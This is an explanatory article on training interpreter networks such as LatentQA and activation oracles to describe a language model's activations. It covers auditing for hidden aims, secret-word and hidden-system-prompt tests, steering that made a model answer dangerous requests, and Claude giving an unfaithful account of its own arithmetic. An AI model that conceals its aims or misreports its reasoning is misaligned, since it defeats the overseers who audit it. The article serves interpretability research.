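# Training neural networks to interpret the activations of other networks

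## What is an interpreter network, and why train one?

An interpreter network is a neural network trained to describe the inside of another neural network, usually in plain language. In most of this work, the network under study, called the target model, is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The interpreter's input is either the numbers that the target model computes on the way to writing text or the target model's weights, the stored numbers that training has fixed. It does not work from the text itself. Its output is a description of what those numbers contain, or an answer to a question about them.

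The research belongs to interpretability, the effort to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Developers do not write a language model's behaviour by hand, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of what they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that testing a model's behaviour can confirm that it has a capability but not that it lacks one. Such tests can also miss an aim that never shows in the output.

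### Inside a transformer

Almost all the target models are transformers. Suppose one receives "Diana, Princess of Wales, was born in". It splits the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a word or smaller. It then looks up a starting vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the vector at "Wales", at first no more than a dictionary entry for that word, comes to reflect the princess named just before it. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers often associate it with the retrieval of stored facts. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that (leaving out some rescaling)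 the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention part has made its addition. This running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters below, is the vector at one layer for one token: the numbers at "Wales" after layer 6, say. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding matrix, converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model continues the sentence, with luck, with "Norfolk".

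### What the older tools return

The activation at "Wales" after layer 6 contains information from the first six layers, but nobody can tell what that information is by looking at the numbers. Several tools help, but each leaves part of the interpretation to a person.

Of these methods, the logit lens takes the least compute. It multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix, computing $W_U h_\ell$, to rank the tokens the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. It does poorly in early layers because the activation is not yet in the form that the output step requires. Even where it works, the user gets a list of single tokens and has to guess the idea that connects them.

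A probe provides even less information, though more reliably. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activation's entries, that outputs a score for one property, such as whether the text concerns a living person. Someone has to think of the property beforehand and collect labelled examples of it. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

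Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. The result is a short list of dictionary entries with strengths, such as 20,417 (strong) and 388 (weak). The entries have no names, so a person or another language model must collect the passages on which an entry is most active and work out what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes this step as sometimes difficult and adds that the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps.

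Following a whole computation takes even more work. When Anthropic traced how such dictionary entries affect one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the result for each prompt, even with prompts only tens of words long. The method also captured only a fraction of what the model computed.

### Training a network to do the reading

The alternative is to treat interpretation as a machine learning task. Researchers collect many activations, each paired with a correct statement about it, and train a network to produce the statement from the activation. They then apply the network to activations for which nobody knows the answer. The effort goes into data and computing time, and the same network can answer many questions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes this approach as "training neural networks end-to-end to make model internals legible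 to humans" and argues that interpretability must scale with compute to keep up with the models.

Training an interpreter network has so far taken a modest amount of computation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples to answer arbitrary questions about activations. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion. One of the methods they compared against needed about 100 trial runs to tune a single setting for its task, whereas the trained model needed only a question in English. People still have to obtain correct statements to train on or find a training signal that doesn't require them, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their natural language autoencoders.

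Most interpreters read activations, and papers often call this kind an activation verbalizer. An activation exists only for a particular input, so these interpreters can at best report what the target model computed on that input. If a model misbehaves only when it sees some rare phrase, its activations on ordinary text may not reveal this. Weights are the same for every input, so an interpreter that reads weights, called a weight-space network, might in principle reveal a behaviour that nobody has triggered yet. The obstacle is that a large model has billions of weights. One way around this is to read only a recent change to the weights.

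Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that its weights shift towards a new task or habit. Researchers use it to turn an ordinary language model into an interpreter, and to create secret behaviours for testing interpreters.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by freezing each original weight matrix $W$ and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in $W$, which is few enough to be a practical input for another network.

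### The untrained forerunners

Two papers from early 2024 had partial success interpreting activations without any training. Language models can already summarize a passage of text, so perhaps they can also summarize an activation.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the target model on a source text and saves one activation. They then write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as a few lines of the form "subject: description" followed by a bare "x". They run a model on this prompt, replace the vector at the placeholder with the saved activation (the "patch"), and let the model continue the text. The second prompt contains no information about the source text, so anything in the output that is specific to that text must have come through the patched vector.

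Their example with the language model Vicuna 13B shows the appeal. They took the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers. The model described the subject as a country in the United Kingdom from layers 1 and 2, a country in Europe from layer 3, a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort from layer 4, and the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales from layer 5. It first named Diana at layer 6, with her dates and her marriage. The descriptions show the last token's activation gradually incorporating the earlier words, which neither a probe nor the logit lens would show in this form.

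They also compared Patchscopes, which needs no training, with trained probes on twelve tasks, such as recovering a company's chief executive from the activation at the company's name. Patchscopes did significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. On the chief executive task, it scored 47.8% and the probe scored 5.0%. The comparison somewhat favored Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any choice of the layer to patch into, while the probe had to rank the right answer first. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training a probe.

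*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) independently introduced nearly the same method, with a prompt that asks the model to repeat or summarize the "message" at the placeholder. Its main test used short descriptions of a text-game world. Given the activation at an object's last mention, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat had to choose between two possible states of the object. It chose correctly in 60 to 80% of cases, with better results from later layers. This is about as accurate as a probe trained on 100 examples, but the lower end is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

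This works only partly, mainly because the model never received such an input in training. The vector inserted at the placeholder comes from a different layer and a different text, so it differs from the vectors that normally occur at that depth. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) attributes the brittleness of both methods to this mismatch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an extreme case, in which an untrained copy of the target model produced nonsense when given a mid-depth activation in place of an ordinary word.

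The other problem is that the reading model adds information of its own. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that yields the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held all of that, or it may have held only "Mount Everest", with the rest being what a language model tends to write next. They therefore score each word by how much its probability falls when they remove the activation but keep the preceding words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report the same limit for their own method, since the layers after the patch can add information that the activation did not hold. In the Diana example, her dates may have been in the layer-6 activation, or the reading model may have recognized her from it and supplied the dates itself. The descriptions matched Wikipedia's much less well for rare names, where the model has less to supply.

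Training addresses the mismatch directly. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target model on activations paired with questions and answers. On questions about a subject's attributes, the copy beat the earlier untrained systems by an average of 38.2 percentage points. It is less clear that training helps with the second problem, because a fine-tuned reader is still a language model that has a great deal of knowledge and tends to complete text.

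### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard terms for that worry. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other.

Anthropic found a clear case of a plausible but false explanation. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and when a user asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced its internal computation, they found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately. Claude was describing itself, but an interpreter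 that learns from human-sounding descriptions runs the same risk. Jacovi and Goldberg warned in 2020 that if a text generator learns from example explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks, which, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes,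 rest on different assumptions and can disagree. One of the simplest is to scramble the target model's weights and see whether the explanations change. If they stay the same, they do not depend on what the model learned. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful everywhere, so they propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Three questions for the evidence

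An interpreter may answer questions about the target model without reading that model's state. For example, an activation at "Wales" may carry enough of the wording for an interpreter to recover the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and then answer from general knowledge, ignoring what the target model computed from it. This shortcut is called text inversion. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies have found such failures to be severe and common in existing interpreters.

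An interpreter network also needs to generalize. Labelled training data can cover only cases where researchers already know what an activation holds, but they want the interpreter to find what they do not know, such as an aim that a model conceals. Success on familiar kinds of question is little evidence that it can do this, unless the skill carries over to behaviours that were absent from the training data.

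The last question is whether the statements are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' interpreters sometimes reported that a passage about a historical dynasty mentioned a particular king when it did not. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) counts such invented details among the main obstacles to using these tools. Readers can catch these errors by checking the passage, but it is harder to catch a statement that fits the passage and still misdescribes what the activation does in later layers.

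## How does a language model take in activations and answer questions about them?

Some language models accept pictures as well as text. An encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the model receives in positions that word vectors would otherwise fill. Pan and colleagues treat activations as another input of this kind. Their task, which they call LatentQA after visual question answering, is to take an activation and any question about it in ordinary language, and answer in ordinary language. The interpreter is a normal language model with some fine-tuning and a small change to how it receives input.

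### Making one training example

Suppose the target model receives the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and replies "It be blue, matey". A researcher runs the target model on the prompt and saves its activations at one layer, but only for the tokens of the second sentence. They also need a question about the model's behaviour with a correct answer, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". (Another language model writes these in practice.)

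The interpreter's prompt starts with placeholder tokens, one for each saved activation, followed by the question. As in Patchscopes, the researcher's code inserts the saved activations at the placeholder positions at a chosen layer. In the remaining layers, attention carries information from the placeholders to the question and then to the position where the answer begins. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the question affects what later tokens take from the placeholders, but not how the interpreter processes the placeholders themselves.

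The training loss is the usual next-token loss, counted on the answer alone. If $A$ is the set of saved activations, $q$ the question and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the tokens of the answer, training changes the interpreter's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid A, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The target model's weights stay fixed. Many of the questions are generic, so the same question has different answers in different examples, and the interpreter has to use the activations to do better than guessing.

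Only the second sentence's activations are saved because the residual stream at the word "pirate" still contains the word itself, and an interpreter given that activation could copy the instruction. The activations at "What color is the sky?" contain information about pirates only because the target model's attention moved it there. For this reason, Pan and colleagues leave out the instruction's activations in part of their data. In their early experiments, interpreters trained on a more naive dataset often failed to generalize.

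### Latent Interpretation Tuning

Pan and colleagues call this training procedure Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT. In the 2026 revision of their paper, the target model is mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the interpreter (their "decoder") starts as a copy of it. They train a LoRA with an inner width of 32 on the copy. A typical input is about 50 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and each activation replaces the interpreter's own vector at one placeholder.

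This leaves the choice of which layer to read from in the target model and which layer to write to in the interpreter. They trained an interpreter for each of 25 combinations and compared the loss on held-out questions. Reading from layer 15, about halfway up, and writing to layer 0 gave the lowest loss, at 1.013. They attribute this to the middle layers having the richest representation of meaning, and to early writing giving the interpreter as many layers as possible to process it. The write layer matters little as long as it is early. Writing to layer 7 gave a loss of 1.017, while writing to layer 30 gave 1.269.

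The researchers' main reading test was to uncover a hidden system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 people or characters, none of whom appeared in the interpreter's training data. The interpreter received activations from the user's message only, and answered questions such as "What is the assistant's most famous discovery?" GPT-4 then chose the most likely persona from the list. If it chose wrong, the interpreter got another dialogue to work from. The interpreter identified every persona on an easy list and 92% on a hard list of scientists only.

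The baseline was GPT-4, which guessed the persona from the whole dialogue, including the target model's replies. LIT beat it by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. For example, when the target model was playing Claude Shannon and hinted at codebreaking, the interpreter could distinguish Shannon from Alan Turing, but GPT-4 could not. The interpreter had an advantage because its activations came from a model that had just processed the system prompt, while GPT-4 had only the replies as evidence of that prompt. The result shows that an interpreter can read the persona from activations on text that doesn't mention it, which is useful for an auditor who has the activations but not the prompt.

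In the second test, LIT answered questions about a subject, such as a country's currency, from the activations of a phrase that names it. LIT beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points, even though each probe had training data for its own task and LIT had none. The probes did better on athletes' playing positions, by 75.9% to 65.2%. Pan and colleagues took the probe scores from the earlier Patchscopes paper rather than running the probes themselves. Text inversion could also explain many of LIT's correct answers, because LIT can give the currency once it recovers the name "Italy" from the activations. These scores are therefore weaker evidence about the target model's state than the persona results are.

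Barez and colleagues list several open technical problems for LatentQA, including how well the learned mapping from activations to text generalizes. Pan and colleagues use data that covers only three kinds of instruction, and they train their interpreter on activations from one layer.

### The activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues kept the basic scheme but widened the range of inputs the interpreter accepts. They trained this interpreter, called an activation oracle, on several kinds of question, which the next section describes, and on activations from three depths in the target model. A third of the examples used activations from 25% of the way up the model, a third from 50% and a third from 75%. Each example contained either one activation or several consecutive ones, and they specified the layer in the prompt.

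One of their training texts is a fragment of a film review, "contains no wit, only labored gags". Suppose a researcher saves the layer-18 activations of three of its tokens. The complete oracle prompt is then:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a negative review?

The correct answer is "Yes". The question marks are the actual placeholder tokens, and no word of the review appears in the prompt. The layer number comes before the placeholders, so the oracle can use it while processing them.

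The same format applies when the target model is withholding information. In one test, the target model has learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researcher asks for the word, the model declines, and the oracle receives the model's activations along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" Later sections cover how often such answers are right.

The oracle also starts as a copy of the target model, with a rank-64 LoRA on all its linear layers. This saves memory during training, because one set of weights serves as both models. The model acts as the target and produces the activations when the LoRA is switched off, then acts as the oracle and answers questions about them when the LoRA is switched on.

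### How the vector goes in

The oracle does not replace the placeholder's vector, as LIT does. It adds the saved activation to it, after first rescaling the activation to the same length. If $h$ is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder and $v$ is the saved activation, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is a vector's length, or norm: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This happens after the oracle's second layer, which is layer 1 when counting from zero.

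For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 20)$, then the length of $h$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ and the length of $v$ is 20. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$. Adding this to $h$ gives $h' = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9)$.

Rescaling lets one oracle take vectors from many sources. Activations from different layers can differ a lot in length. Without rescaling, a short one would barely change the placeholder's vector and a very long one would overwhelm it, so a user would have to find a suitable strength for each source. With rescaling, the added vector is always as long as the placeholder's original vector. However, this removes information about the length of $v$. If $v$ had been $(0, 2000)$, the result would still be $(3, 9)$, so anything that the target model encodes in the length of an activation is lost.

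Karvonen and colleagues switched from replacement, which LIT uses, to addition because with replacement the oracle's own vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training. Before the point of injection, these vectors grew 20-fold with injection at layer 0 and 100,000-fold with injection at layer 1. This happened in all three open models they tried, and they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that replacement discards the placeholder's vector, so little in training stops it from growing. Addition keeps the vector in the sum, so excessive growth would disrupt the computation that follows.

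Replacing the word vector can still work. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the same paper replaced the vector at layer 0, scaled it by a constant, and trained all the weights instead of a LoRA. Natural language autoencoders also replace the vector. But addition seems to be better on the open model Qwen3-8B. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that every run that replaced the word vector did significantly worse, although it did not test this formally.

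The case for layer 1 over layer 0 is weaker. The choice made no difference to training loss for the two smaller open models. For Llama-3.3-70B, layer 1 gave about 10% lower training loss than layer 0, which also performed 1 to 11% worse on three tests. Pan and colleagues had found layer 0 best, but the next layer they tried was 7. Bauer and colleagues suggest that vectors at the start of the residual stream point in quite different directions from those in all later layers, so an activation from a middle layer fits better after the oracle has done a little processing.

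They also tried doubling the strength of the injection, which in the example would give $(3, 14)$. Overall performance barely changed, but the score on tests for invented or plainly wrong answers improved from 79% to 85%. They suspect that language models tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over tokens and rarely base a whole answer on one token. An oracle given a single activation has to do this, so a stronger signal may help.

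### Which activations to give it

A user still has to decide which layer and which tokens to read. On classification questions, the oracle did about equally well with activations from its three training depths and from 33% and 66% depth, where it had never trained. It did much worse at 0% and 10% depth. Very early activations contain less of the relevant information and are also unlike anything in the training data, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. The layer mattered more on the tests with hidden secrets, where activations from 50% depth gave better results than activations from 75%.

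Bauer and colleagues found a peak slightly higher up in Qwen3-8B, at 62% depth. On their own tests, the original design scored 0.244 after correcting for chance. Moving to this layer added 0.025. Feeding in five neighbouring layers at once added 0.05, but made prompts longer and training slower.

Using activations from more tokens usually helps too. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. In the secret-word test, however, a single activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than the full sequence. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which selection of activations gives the right answer, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend the full sequence as a default. But a full sequence also makes text inversion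 easier, so they gave single activations extra weight in the classification training data.

### Reading the difference between two models

The input can also be a vector that no model computed, such as the difference between two activations. To find out what fine-tuning changed, a researcher can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, subtract one activation from the other at the same layer and token, and give the oracle the result. The subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, including most of what they represent about the prompt.

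Karvonen and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned on bad advice. They used a prompt asking for a short joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the activation differences for the first ten tokens and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" For a model trained on risky financial advice, the oracle's answers pointed to finance, which the prompt never mentions. The oracle had not been trained on difference vectors or on activations from fine-tuned models.

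Rescaling matters a great deal here because a difference can be far shorter than an ordinary activation. Suppose the original model computes $(10, 4)$ and the fine-tuned one $(10, 4.5)$. The difference is $(0, 0.5)$, and adding it to $h = (3, 4)$ by the formula gives $(3, 9)$ again. The oracle gets a full-strength signal even though fine-tuning changed the activation by less than 5%. But a difference that is mostly noise is also scaled to full strength, and the oracle's input doesn't include the original size of the change.

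### Running the interpreter backwards

An interpreter can also change the target model. During training, the activations are fixed and the interpreter's weights change to make the right answer more likely. For steering, Pan and colleagues fix the interpreter's weights, choose the answer they want, and ask how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely:

$$A \leftarrow A + \eta \, \nabla_{A} \log p_\theta(a \mid A, q)$$

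The gradient $\nabla_A$ measures how much a small increase in each number in the activations would change the log-probability of the answer $a$, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the question is "How will the model speak?" and the answer is "Like a pirate", repeated steps move the activations towards ones for which the interpreter would give that answer.

In practice, they pass the gradient further back, into a small LoRA on the target model's layers up to the one the interpreter reads, because editing activations one by one would be slow every time the model runs. This fine-tunes the target model without examples of the desired output. To get questions and answers in the style the interpreter was trained on, they give the target model an instruction such as "Please speak like a pirate" and have the interpreter answer 15 standard questions about the resulting activations. They then train the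 LoRA on unrelated prompts so that the interpreter gives those same answers.

They tested this on social bias, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype. Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 64.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. Steering with LIT reduced this to 60.9% and the average gap in log-likelihood within a pair from 4.05 to 3.70. LIT was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures. However, ordinary preference training, which raises the probability of preferred sentences over rejected ones, reached 61.7% and 3.82, within the error margins of LIT's result. LIT's clearer advantage is that it needed only a description of the goal, while preference training used a dataset of 2,000 sequences labelled as biased or unbiased.

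LIT had mixed results when steering sentiment, which a classifier scored from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Steering towards positive text with LIT gave 2.83, barely above the 2.80 from asking the model for positive text and below the 3.19 from RepE, an older steering method. LIT was the best method for steering towards negative text, where lower scores are better, with 2.41 against 2.52 for RepE.

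The most striking examples are anecdotal, and Pan and colleagues selected them. A model steered to love the Golden Gate Bridge suggested, in fluent English, spending ten dollars at the bridge's toll plaza, while a model steered with RepE lapsed into gibberish. Pan and colleagues note that RepE is designed for concepts with two opposite poles, which an obsession with a bridge lacks. When steered towards malicious personas, the model also gave harmful answers to all 30 dangerous requests, while the unsteered model gave none. The researchers did not compare this steering with other kinds of fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the interpreter contributed.

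*Steering Reasoning Models by Editing Their Activation Explanations* (2026) introduces *VERS*, a newer method that avoids the gradient. It builds on natural language autoencoders, which can turn an activation into text and text back into an activation. VERS edits the text and rebuilds the activation from the edited text.

Pan and colleagues argue that successful steering is evidence that the interpreter's answers are based on the activations. If they weren't, there would be no reason for the gradient to push the target model towards the intended behaviour. This is a fair argument that the interpreter isn't purely guessing. But steering adds up gradients from many prompts, so errors on individual prompts can average out, which doesn't happen when an auditor asks about a single activation.

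## Where do the training answers come from?

Every training example for an interpreter needs a correct answer, but researchers have no reference that pairs activations with true descriptions. They do have the text that produced each activation and the text the target model wrote afterwards. They use a fact about one of these texts as the label, assuming that the activation contains the same fact.

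### Instructions as labels

The answers in Pan and colleagues' LatentQA dataset come from system prompts. If the prompt includes an instruction to be formal, for example, the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" is "Formal and professional". The saved activations come from the system prompt alone, the user's message alone, or the message and the reply together.

This assumes that the target model follows the instruction and that the activations at the saved tokens still carry it. The assumption is fairly safe for tone, which affects every sentence of the reply, but less safe for details. Bauer and colleagues argue that many of the questions concern specifics of a complicated prompt that are hard to retrieve from the activations. An interpreter can't learn to read information that the activations don't contain, so these examples may teach it to guess. The researchers suspect that the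 dataset encourages both vague and invented answers.

### Existing datasets as labels

For their activation oracle, Karvonen and colleagues also turned seven existing classification datasets into yes/no questions. The text "The city of Paris is in Italy" goes with the question "Is this statement true?" and the answer "No". Another dataset tests whether two sentences are consistent, such as one saying that a man is inspecting a uniform and another saying that the man is sleeping. Some datasets give only the correct category for each text, so the researchers asked about a wrong category half the time to get questions with the answer "No". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 wordings of each question.

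These labels took little work to obtain because the datasets already existed, but they describe the text rather than the target model. In the Paris example, the label "No" is based on geography. The target model may not have computed whether the claim is true by the layer and token at which the researchers saved the activation. If it hadn't, "No" is still the correct answer about the sentence, but it doesn't describe anything in the activation.

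### The surrounding text as a label

In the largest part of the oracle's training data, the answers are tokens from the passage itself. The researchers save the activations of one or more consecutive tokens in a passage and train the oracle to predict the tokens just before or just after them. Suppose the passage is "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon and returns before dark", and the saved activations are those at "at noon". Counting each word as a token, the answer is "leaves the harbour" if the prompt asks for the previous three tokens, and "and returns before" if it asks for the next three. The answer never includes the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

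This is called context prediction, and it is self-supervised: the passage supplies its own answer. Nobody has to label it, and no language model has to write a question, so any collection of text yields as many examples as the researchers have computing time for. Karvonen and colleagues drew half of theirs from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. The full mixture has a million examples:

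| Training task | Examples | Sample question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | What are the next 10 tokens? | The passage itself |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 (48,000 from each of seven datasets) | Is this a negative review? | Existing labels |
| System prompt questions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction |

They did little to tune these proportions, but they did check whether context prediction helps beyond adding more data. On Qwen3-8B, they compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each, one with only questions and answers and one with 60% context prediction. The second mixture did better on most tests, even though it had far fewer questions and answers.

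Context prediction assumes that the neighbouring text is a good guide to what the activation contains. This is partly true of the preceding tokens, because the target model has just processed them, but an oracle that learns to produce them is learning text inversion. Someone else wrote the web page, so the tokens that follow may not be what the target model expected or planned. Bauer and colleagues add that predicting these later tokens may require knowing only the earlier text, and little about what the model is thinking. When they replaced the web text with reasoning that the target model had written, their overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.274, which they call a modest effect.

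### The model's behaviour as a label

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tried to make sure that the label is true of the model and not only of the text. They wanted to read what a model assumes about its user. If someone asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, the model has apparently assumed that the user is a woman. They call this assumption a revealed belief. It can be the right label for the activation even if it is wrong about the user.

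Their training set covers 80 attributes of users, such as marital status and how often someone exercises, with six held out for testing. In one record, the system prompt is "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month" and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The intended label is "monthly". To find out whether the target model uses this information, the researchers sample two replies and ask GPT-4.1-mini which exercise frequency the model assumed in each. They ask up to ten times per reply, with the options in a different order. They keep the record only if "monthly" is the most likely answer, and by a larger margin than with an empty system prompt. This comparison helps exclude records where the reply reflects something the model assumes about every user, such as that they are American, rather than the system prompt.

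For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 78,964 of 399,232 candidate records passed, or about one in five. For the 70-billion-weight version, about one in four passed. Stronger language models then checked the records that passed again and wrote questions and answers about them. The interpreter receives only the activations from the user's message, not those from the sentence about exercise.

The low pass rate casts some doubt on labels that come from instructions alone, because a fact in the system prompt clearly doesn't always show up in what the model does next. But four out of five labels in other datasets aren't necessarily wrong, since the prompts here are artificial and the researchers required clear evidence in the replies.

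They also tested the interpreter on real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. Its answers matched the stated gender in 61% of cases and the model's revealed belief in 73%. A linear probe trained on the stated gender was worse at predicting the model's belief. One would expect these results if the interpreter reads the model's assumptions, but also if the interpreter, which starts as a copy of the same model, recovers the conversation and makes the same assumptions itself.

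### Why these labels reward text inversion

The same ambiguity affects all the labels above. Let $x$ be the input text and $q$ the question, and suppose that someone could work out the label $y$ from the text alone, so that $y = f(x, q)$ for some rule $f$. One interpreter might read the target model's state, $s(x, q)$, and report it. Another might use the activations to recover a copy of the text, $\hat{x}$, and answer $f(\hat{x}, q)$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that an interpreter gives to the correct answer, so it does not depend on how the interpreter arrived at that probability. If the recovered text is good enough and the model's state agrees with the label, both interpreters get the same loss, and training does not favor either.

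Suppose the target model follows the system prompt's instruction to use a formal tone. The state-reading interpreter finds formality in the activations, while the text-inverting interpreter recovers the words "be formal" from them. Both give "Formal" a probability of 0.9, so both have a loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$.

Now suppose the target model ignores the instruction and is about to write something casual. The label is still "Formal", because it comes from the prompt. The text-inverting interpreter again has a loss of 0.11. The state-reading interpreter detects a casual tone, gives "Formal" a probability of only 0.1, and has a loss of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Here training pushes towards text inversion, because the state-reading interpreter gets the higher loss even though it is right about the model.

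Choi and colleagues handle this second situation by filtering out records in which the model's behaviour disagrees with the system prompt, so an interpreter is no longer penalized for being right about the model. But the two interpreters tie on the remaining records, because the text and the behaviour agree there. Telling the interpreters apart would require the removed records, with labels that follow the model's behaviour.

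Leaving out the instruction's activations makes text inversion harder, and so does training on single activations, as in two-thirds of the oracle's classification examples. But even one activation can reveal a good deal of text, so inversion remains a concern. In a system built by Zhao and colleagues, one model reconstructs a passage of up to 64 tokens from its last activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, after several rounds of further training, the system scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for a LatentQA interpreter and 0.423 for an activation oracle.

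That margin probably overstates inversion's advantage, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the rewards for the further training. Before that training, the system scored 0.458, close to the LatentQA interpreter's score. The system's scores before and after the training both support the narrower claim that pure inversion can do about as well as direct question answering when the questions are about the text. The next section discusses whether existing interpreters actually work this way.

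### Labels that would tell them apart

A better label would follow from the activation but not from the input text. One option is facts that exist only in the target model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues made such facts to test their interpreting network, not to train it. They invented 100 people, each with a home country and five favourite things, and shuffled these attributes so that names gave no clue to them. Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like cricket. They fine-tuned the target model on these facts and then gave it only the sentence "My name is Ahmed Hassan".

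An interpreter learns nothing about cricket by recovering this sentence perfectly. If it guesses from the name and gives "cricket" a probability of 0.02, its loss is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.91$. If the activations do contain the fact and an interpreter that reads the state gives "cricket" a probability of 0.8, its loss is about 0.22, so this time the loss favours reading the state.

Producing these facts takes a lot of work. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write 500 short texts about each person, 50,000 in total, and then had to fine-tune every target model on them. This yielded 600 facts per model, while context prediction supplies 600,000 examples without any new writing. The facts may also be missing from the activations the interpreter reads. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing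 gives 50%. If a person's name doesn't reliably make the model represent the fact in its activations, training on these labels would again teach the interpreter to guess.

Interventions break the link to the text in another way. A researcher edits the activations, lets the target model continue, and labels the edited activations with what the model then does. If an edit makes the model treat a woman as a man while the conversation stays the same, an interpreter that answers from the original conversation will be wrong. Choi and colleagues tested their interpreters with edits of this kind. Each edit required ten new questions and answers, 20 optimization steps and, for most attributes, five sampled replies for another model to judge. Their results show why such labels could be worth the extra computation. An interpreter that read one middle layer and another that read every layer were about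 equally good at stating the model's beliefs, but the one-layer version was much worse at changing them. The one-layer interpreter may have been inverting text, or editing one layer may just be too weak to change the beliefs. A later section covers interpreters trained on the results of patching experiments.

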